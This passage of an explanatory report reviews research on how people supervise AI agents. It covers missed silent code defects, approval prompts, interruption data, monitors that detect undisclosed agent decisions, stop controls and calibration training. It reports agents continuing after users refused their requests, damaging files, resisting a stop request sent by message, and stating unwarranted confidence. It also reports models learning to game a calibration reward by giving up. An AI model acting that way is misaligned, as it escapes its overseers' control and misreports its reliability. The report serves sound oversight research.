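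An agent may also keep going after a user refuses its requests. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had tried to set.

### Where checks fail

With an approval prompt, the supervisor at least knows she has something to decide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that came with no such signal. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On another two, it contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers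 had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The researchers traced how far each person's checking had got:

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
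| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

People did more than the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a simple failure to check explains few of the missed errors. The most common problem was a check that couldn't have found the error. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Asking the agent to "check the code" was another general check that left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

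After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed the defect (79%). In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether their code was sound.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have found the others.

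Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks addressed the right requirement, and they interpreted the results better. Their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after), so people can evidently get better at finding errors without becoming less confident in their work. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone received the feedback and no group went without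 it for comparison.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often participants fixed a silent defect after an earlier task had failed its tests. They fixed it in 12 of 24 cases when the defect was in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the pattern is real, a single success was enough to undo the effect of a failure.

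But the 11 cases came from six people. If they had fixed one more defect, for a total of 2 of 11, the resulting difference, or a larger one, would occur by chance about 14% of the time under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but no adjustment can be very reliable with so few cases.

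The broader comparison showed no benefit from a visible failure. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the defects came before or after the failed tests in a round. This comparison is also flawed, because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second. The researchers treat the rapid loss of alertness as suggestive, so it isn't a firm basis for scheduling supervision.

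### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Outside the laboratory, people seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

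Anthropic suggests that users switch with experience from approving each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could be the better approach. The testers who saw 50 prompts caught very few dangerous commands, and someone who no longer has to approve harmless commands can focus on the direction of the work.

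Experienced users may interrupt more often without overseeing the agent any better. A new user can refuse a command at the approval prompt, but an experienced user who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting, so the same objection is counted as an interruption. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, as the study acknowledges.

Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of interrupting at each action the agent takes. She would interrupt 4.9% of five-action turns and 11.4% of twelve-action turns, without watching any more closely. These lengths are realistic, since Anthropic's expertise study found about five actions per prompt among people new to their task's subject and twelve among experts. That study measured knowledge of the task, while the study of interruptions counted sessions, so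 their results can't be combined exactly. But a rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% needn't mean closer supervision.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows how many errors people missed, so the study can't establish which strategy is safer.

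Users who know the subject seem better at rescuing a session. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of those with expert users and 4% of those with novices. The comparison is slightly circular, because a model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. But it agrees with the Python results, in which knowledge of the work helped and familiarity with agents didn't. A housing officer who has run 750 sessions might interrupt confidently and still not think to ask about date formats.

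### Most corrections come after the agent stops

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) examined a larger version of the public SWE-chat collection, with almost 18,000 coding sessions. Developers using Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns while the agent was working. They pushed back after 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure once it had finished.

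Objecting afterwards is often enough for unreleased code, because the developer can discard the change. It would not have helped with letters that had already gone out. Frequent objections also don't mean that people find the hidden errors. Developers pushed back about as often when the agent had written almost all the code as when they had shared the writing with it, but an automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the agent-written code (0.47 per 1,000 lines, against 0.15). The projects may have differed in other ways, but a program can have a security flaw and still appear to work.

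The two sets of usage data differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. SWE-chat covers open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, so its users may give clearer instructions than most, or the two teams may have counted questions differently.

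Most turns in both datasets are short. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. In SWE-chat, the median was about 20 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran for more than 55 minutes. The overall rates are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works alone for several hours.

### When developers say they look

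Interviews help explain why so much supervision happens late. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into review afterwards, but rarely watched the agent in between. They mostly gave it small tasks, so there was often little to watch. When they noticed a problem partway through, some found that redirecting the agent didn't work and had to stop it and start again.

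Reviewing the agent's work took so long that the developers relied on shortcuts. They judged it by the plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed for anything odd. Other studies have found weaknesses in each shortcut. Agents often abandon parts of their plans, and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the tests. In unfamiliar areas, some developers simply trusted the agent. One ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although the three models that Kaddour and colleagues compared were usually wrong together.

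The larger survey suggests more active supervision. Salerno and colleagues asked people how they oversee agents and allowed several answers. Of those surveyed, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent, 52% check the result at the end and 40% let it run with little monitoring. The two studies can both be right, because someone who interrupts once a week can truthfully give the first answer. In the survey, 70% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32% said they watched less closely once the agent had proved reliable. Deadlines mattered too. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver some work described his approach as "I'm not going to read anything."

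An agent that persists while visibly struggling may bring its supervisor back sooner. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took an unusually long run as a sign that the agent had gone off track, and about one in six interruptions in Anthropic's data came when the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. The housing agent also persisted, but it finished each step on schedule, so its supervisor had no such cue.

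In the interviews, one developer estimated that the agent was wrong about 10% of the time when it explained its own actions, and said it sounded "very confident", so "you don't get to know". This fits the argument that a confident tone hides errors, but it is one person's impression, and he had evidently learned to distrust the tone.

### Missed errors and late interventions

None of these studies timed the interval from the first sign of an error to the supervisor's intervention. The tester experiment recorded a single decision to approve or refuse, and how many prompts came before it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded whether people fixed a defect and how long the whole task took, but not when they first noticed the defect. The usage data show how often people interrupt, and SWE-chat also shows how often they wait until the agent has finished. The interviews record when people believe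 they look at the agent's work.

Turning a detection rate into a delay requires further assumptions. The housing officer had to notice the error by 13:55 to stop the letters. Suppose she looks at the work at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and each look independently has the same chance of success as a participant in *Looks Fine to Me*, 28 in 71. She will then notice the error in time about 78% of the time. With the testers' rate of 13.6%, she will notice it in time about 35% of the time.

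But the looks are unlikely to be independent. If she repeats the same check every hour, it will probably fail each time for the same reason, and she will be hardly more likely to notice in time than if she had looked once.

The studies also don't show how the agent's confidence affects intervention, because none of them varied it. In the tester experiment, people approved commands, which have no tone. *Looks Fine to Me* varied whether the code was right and whether the tests exposed the defect, so the reassurance it controlled came from a passing test, not the agent's wording. To isolate the effect of confidence, an experiment would have to plant the same error at the same point in a long session, randomly vary how sure the agent sounds, and measure how long people take to step in.

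## Interfaces and work routines that prompt people to look again

If the housing officer looks at the agent's work every hour but repeats the same check, the later checks add little. Software designers can change what she sees, what she must do before she approves something, and how much she can still undo. Her employer can change who checks the work and when. Each of these changes helps with a different step of intervention, but some make another step harder.

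### Displays that help people find errors

Most agent software shows a trace, a running list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots, but a supervisor may not read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display would help people oversee an agent that operates a web browser. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people ran several tasks at once with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth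 price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks might explain some of the difference.

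People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket price" looks the same whether the agent read the right price or guessed it. Since good and bad runs can produce the same flowchart, a reasonable process should make a supervisor only slightly less suspicious that something went wrong. The housing agent's process of merging records, matching payments and calculating arrears was also reasonable.

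For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the trace and linked each item to its evidence. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
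| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judging by the published averages, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one. With so few people, the time saved could also be due to chance. The clearest change was an unwelcome rise in confidence among people who missed an error.

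Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were at fault. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the same problem when they checked their map against the receiver that supplied its position data. A safer display would leave a requirement unticked until something other than the agent had confirmed it.

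The list of assumptions seems more promising, because it points to what might be wrong without implying that the rest is right. If the assistant had written "I read the dates in the second file as month first", the housing officer would have had a usable cue at 10:25.

### Finding choices the agent did not mention

A list of assumptions helps only if the important one is on it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench to see whether AI monitors can find consequential choices that coding agents made without telling the user. It has three parts:

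- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted rules from a program's written requirements. The monitor had to find the behaviour that the requirements no longer covered.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each program so that its existing tests still passed. One change, for example, made a scoring program accept similar answers when it should have required exact matches.
- In FeedbackTrace, they took 100 real sessions from the SWE-chat collection and cut each one off before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that led to the objection.

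The housing agent's mistake resembles the SpecGAP cases, since nobody had told it how to read the dates.

On the real sessions, the eight models tested averaged 0.42 out of 1 for identifying the decision, and the best scored 0.51. The team then organised each log by fixed rules, grouping the user's requests with the agent's actions and replies. This raised the average to 0.47 and improved the scores of seven of the eight models. Monitors like these could add useful items to a list of assumptions, but a supervisor couldn't treat a short list as proof that it was complete. The real sessions also include only decisions that a user noticed and disputed, and choices that users missed may be harder to detect.

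AgentMonBench doesn't test whether people act on what a monitor finds. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a program that adds a panel beside an agent's chat. While the agent works, the panel lists decisions it has made and other directions to explore. With Sidecar, the 16 participants felt more involved, switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the main task.

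Pu and colleagues chose a quiet panel because people they had interviewed disliked the idea of pop-ups. One interviewee expected to react with "don't tell me what to do". But a quiet panel can't attract the attention of someone who has left the screen, so it suits waits of a few minutes better than the housing officer's morning-long wait. The study didn't measure whether people caught more errors with the panel.

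### Committing to a judgement first

A supervisor looking at the right evidence still has to decide whether to accept the work. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes her think before she can accept a machine's answer. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists, before designers tried them with AI.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

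| | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing step first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all the meals, they made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). Judging from the averages, people with a forcing step did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting good work.

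People found the system more complex when it included a forcing step, but not more mentally demanding. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

An interface can also force people to think while they read the AI's answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong et al., 2025) reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. The AI's suggestions came with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left some of the work to the reader. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

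The evidence is weaker for agents' plans. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who identified assumptions relied least on faulty work, significantly less than those who answered the "what if" questions but not significantly less than those who did neither. People nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

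Before she opens the agent's results, the housing officer could choose ten tenants and work out their balances from the bank records. If her figures differ from the agent's, she has a specific disagreement to investigate. She might tire of doing this every month, and the effects of forcing could fade with repetition. Researchers have mostly tested it within single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*.

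### Reviewing plans, every action or only risky ones

Designers also have to choose when to ask for a decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on reviewing a plan, but people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting problematic actions once they were visible. No strategy was best on every rating. Interviews suggested that people needed to recognise when a decision was needed, as well as have the controls to intervene.

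Plan review therefore mostly works by letting a supervisor correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. It does not help the supervisor correct a choice that the plan leaves out.

Having to approve every action lets the officer stop any of them, but most of the prompts will be for harmless actions, and the professional testers who faced a dangerous command among many routine ones usually approved it. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. "Run setup.py", for example, sounds routine whatever the script does. The officer could judge a prompt such as "Send 214 letters, 60 of them to tenants who have never been in arrears".

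An assistant that asks only about risky actions takes up less of the user's attention, but someone has to decide which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The question can also come too late. Converting dates in a working copy looks harmless and sending letters looks risky, so the assistant would first ask the housing officer just before the letters went out, four hours after the mistake. Asking then protects the tenants only if the assistant holds the letters until she answers.

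Commercial products already mix these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that the user can change its details. This is more useful than a yes-or-no choice when the officer wants to send most of the letters and hold back a few.

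### Automated reviewers and interventions that backfire

An automated reviewer can read every action and call in a person for a few of them. How much this helps depends on what happens to the actions it flags. Suppose it flags 89% of dangerous commands, the share that Anthropic's auto mode blocked. Blocking them automatically would stop all of that 89%, but passing them to a person who refuses only 17%, as the testers did early in a session, would stop about 15% of dangerous commands. A person would probably refuse more if the prompt explained why the reviewer had flagged the command. Even so, it's safer to keep a flagged action blocked until the person gives a reason to allow it.

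Reviewers can also correct an agent's work, which may do harm if the work was sound. *ReplayRCA* tested this with agents that handled refunds, emails and stock for a simulated shop. Five AI supervisors watched 87 recorded runs. Once per run, each supervisor could replace an irreversible action with a different one before it happened. The researchers then restored the shop to its state just before the replaced action and let the agent continue, five times with the replacement and five times with the original action.

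On the 62 runs heading for failure, the supervisors' interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. Depending on the supervisor, they also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs heading for success, but this did almost no damage because the agent usually completed the task anyway. The worst example of harm came from a separate test in which models diagnosed finished failures. In one run, the agent succeeded three times out of five when it repeated its original action, but failed all five times when it made the refund one model proposed instead.

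*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) provides better evidence of damage to good runs, because it compared the same tasks with and without automatic interventions. In one set of 100 question-answering tasks, interventions rescued 7 runs that would have failed and spoiled 11 that would have succeeded. The difference between 7 and 11 could be chance, but the 11 spoiled runs show that interventions can do harm.

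Let r be the share of failing runs that interventions rescue and d the share of successful runs that they spoil. If the agent fails with probability p, intervening in every run helps only when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, or

p > d ÷ (r + d)

For one model in the study, this threshold was 74%. The model failed 85.3% of its tasks, and interventions helped or made no difference. If 20% of runs would fail without intervention, as the housing officer estimated, interventions with the same r and d would spoil about 11 runs for every one they rescued.

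The two studies may differ because *ReplayRCA* allowed one intervention per run, while the other study's agents faced three or more in 78% of the tasks. The threshold also applies to changing the agent's work, which is riskier than reading it. A supervisor who is unsure should pause the agent at a safe point and review its work before correcting anything.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

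Summer Yue couldn't stop her OpenClaw agent by messaging it, so a reliable stop control has to work outside the conversation. The software that runs the agent should end the process directly, withdraw the agent's access to files and accounts, and freeze anything it has queued, such as the housing officer's letters. A supervisor can test the control on a harmless run before she needs it.

Another approach is to give people longer to act. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate computers, recommends using drafts, trial runs, deletions that can be undone and actions carried out in stages wherever possible. It includes no experiment measuring how much these help, but the housing case shows how extra time can help. The officer was five minutes late, so if the mail system had held the letters for ten minutes, she would have stopped them all without noticing the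 error any sooner. If it had held them until she released them, her lateness would have delayed the letters, but no wrong ones would have gone out.

Staged execution limits the damage from an irreversible action. The officer could release ten letters, compare them with the bank records and then release the rest. If 30% of the letters are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong letter 97% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%. Staging is a good defence against an error that affects a whole file, such as a misread date format, but a poor one against rare mistakes.

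To place these controls well, designers need to know how late an intervention can still work. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for evaluating alarms on robots, measures this. It saves the robot's state at several points during a task, then returns to each point and tries the available interventions. This shows how late each intervention can still rescue the task and whether it is worth the delay. Developers could do the same with office agents by planting an error in a test session. The housing officer could not have intervened usefully after 13:55, so even an accurate alarm at 14:00 would have come too late.

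### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need deliberate friction, meaning steps that slow people down and make them think. They think smoother work can weaken a supervisor's attention and skill. They propose that the supervisor record her own view before seeing the agent's, and answer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important.

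They also propose changes to the working day. Employers would enforce breaks, move people between tasks, split long sessions among several people and have supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers would also stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve. A tired supervisor may not realise that she has stopped reading carefully, but a scheduled break or change of shift doesn't depend on her noticing. Practising without AI could also help her diagnose errors faster.

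Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's drafts to see whether supervisors catch them. This would make mistakes more common, which might keep people looking. In the early automation experiments, people caught more failures when the machine's reliability varied. But a few misses prove little, because someone who catches half of all errors will miss three in a row one time in eight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

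Their case draws mainly on research in other settings, and they did not test the proposals with people supervising agents. Rotation also has a drawback, because a colleague who takes over halfway through has to learn what the agent has done.

The main practical objection is that friction drives people to switch safeguards off. In 80 of the 290 file reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent had run with automatic approval. Some users had chosen that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how much damage prompts prevented for people who kept them on. But the objection is sound. If half of users switch off a safeguard that catches 60% of errors, it catches 30% overall, which is less than a safeguard that catches 40% and that everyone keeps on.

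*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as limited, which suggests that making the reviewer stop and check is easier to justify before an irreversible action, or when an agent has made a choice that could change the result, than before every command. An employer could forbid staff to switch safeguards off, but a rule can't stop them from clicking "approve" without reading.

### A schedule for an eight-hour session

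Next month, the housing agent will process records from every estate between 09:00 and 17:00, and the arrears letters are due to go out at 17:00. On the earlier assumptions (ten-minute checks, one error in 20 hours and an hour of rework for each hour an error goes unnoticed), the officer should check about every 2 hours 35 minutes, with an extra check early on and another before the deadline. Nobody has tested this schedule as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies in strength.

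| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | The officer works out ten tenants' balances from the bank records, choosing tenants from different files | Deciding first reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and the work keeps her in practice |
| 08:50 | She reviews the plan, asks what it assumes about each file, limits the agent to drafts and tests the stop control | Plan review went with fewer problematic actions in the study by Chen and colleagues |
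| 09:30 | She compares dates from every file with the bank records | An early error affects everything after it, and the bank records don't depend on the agent |
| 11:30 | She reads the agent's assumptions and traces several matched payments back to the bank | The specification did best in the comparison of summaries by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but its ticks may give false confidence |
| 14:00 | A colleague takes over the check and recalculates some arrears by hand | Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, and a new person is less likely to repeat the same check |
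| 16:00 | The officer compares the draft letters with her ten balances | A ten-minute check leaves her 50 minutes, and she needed 35 last time |
| 17:00 | She releases ten letters, checks them as sent and then releases the rest | The remaining letters stay unsent if she finds an error or is delayed |

The four checks between 09:30 and 16:00 take 40 minutes. If nobody looked until 17:00, errors would cause an average of 96 minutes of rework. If every check caught every error present, the average would fall by 73 minutes to 23. But if each check independently caught only 40% of errors, rework would average 57 minutes. That rate is close to the share of silent defects that people fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. The checks would then save 39 minutes and take 40, so they would be worthwhile only because they might also stop wrong letters. A fifth check of the same quality at 12:45 would save another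 nine minutes and take ten, so the officer would gain more by improving the existing four.

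## Training agents to show doubt, report problems and stop

The housing officer would find more errors in her checks if the agent told her which files it was unsure about. Its training partly determines whether it does. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its output and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some common scoring methods favour answers that sound sure, and several research teams have tried to change that.

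### How training rewards unwarranted confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the accuracy scores developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess rather than answer "I don't know". Some errors start earlier, when the model learns to predict text, because a detail that appears only once in the training data gives it no pattern to learn. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for such details, but accuracy scores discourage this.

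Human preferences can have a similar effect. Developers often have people choose the better of two answers, then train a reward model to predict those choices and score the assistant's answers. In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* identified this process as a key source of overconfidence, because the people choosing were biased against answers that expressed doubt.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence rating (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when people had rejected the answer. The team then retrained a reward model to give good answers higher scores when they came with high confidence, and bad answers higher scores when they came with low confidence. After training with this reward model,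 Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school maths problems was 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

Later work showed that training can make a model overconfident even without human raters. A model rewarded only for correct answers gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for an answer it was sure of, so the reward doesn't discourage it from stating 100% confidence every time.

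The evidence that training a model to flatter people harms its calibration is weaker. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers and using confident language. Despite the paper's title, the model's calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options, so the model's wording could have become more confident without affecting the result.

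Users' ratings also give developers a reason to build models that avoid plain disagreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In a separate test where a user repeatedly argued against the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

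People nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. A company choosing between these versions by user satisfaction would therefore have reason to reject the most reliable one, though not to add more flattery.

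The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. If so, developers could make the accurate version more popular without making it less accurate.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for being right and penalise it when its stated confidence doesn't match the result. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

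y − (q − y)²

The penalty, (q − y)², is called the Brier score. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Suppose that chance is 60%:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
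|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Claiming 95% confidence earns slightly more when the answer is right but loses much more when it is wrong. A reward based only on whether the answer is right would average 0.6 at either confidence level.

When the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct, its average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also gains by finding an answer more likely to be correct. It can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence, because that earns zero.

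That protection disappears if the penalty is too large. If developers double it, a model that states its confidence accurately earns an average reward of p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average by trying, but nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn this trick. They trained a small model to answer questions from a set of documents, some of which were missing. With the doubled penalty, the model answered 10% of the hardest questions and 53% of the easiest correctly, compared with 21% and 63% under right-or-wrong training. With the ordinary penalty, its accuracy was within about one percentage point of right-or-wrong training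 at every level of difficulty. Some models trained with badly designed rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

To a supervisor, "Unknown" is better than a confident mistake, but here the model was giving up on questions it could otherwise have answered.

### What calibration training achieves

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier-based reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the paragraphs. They then gave the model similar questions and six other tests, including ones on maths, science and trivia. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

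| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar questions, Brier-based reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, Brier-based reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

We would expect the figures for right-or-wrong training from a model that stated almost 100% confidence every time. The Brier-based reward made confidence much more informative with little or no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on maths problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% versus 72.9%).

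Better instructions alone helped much less. When the team asked the model with right-or-wrong training to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on the similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests, with a gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An office agent constantly works with files and software that weren't in its training, so the results on unfamiliar tests are a better guide to what its supervisor could expect.

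The method also requires developers to find out whether each answer was right. A program can check a maths answer, but a person has to compare merged rent records with the bank's. If developers score an agent's code with tests that miss certain defects, the agent will learn to be confident in code with those defects.

No training makes confidence perfectly accurate, so developers may also want to choose whether it errs too high or too low. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that all make accurate confidence the best choice but differ in how severely they punish overconfidence and underconfidence. Models trained with these rewards tended to err in the expected direction. An underconfident agent would suit work where missed errors would do serious harm, although its supervisor would spend more time checking sound results.

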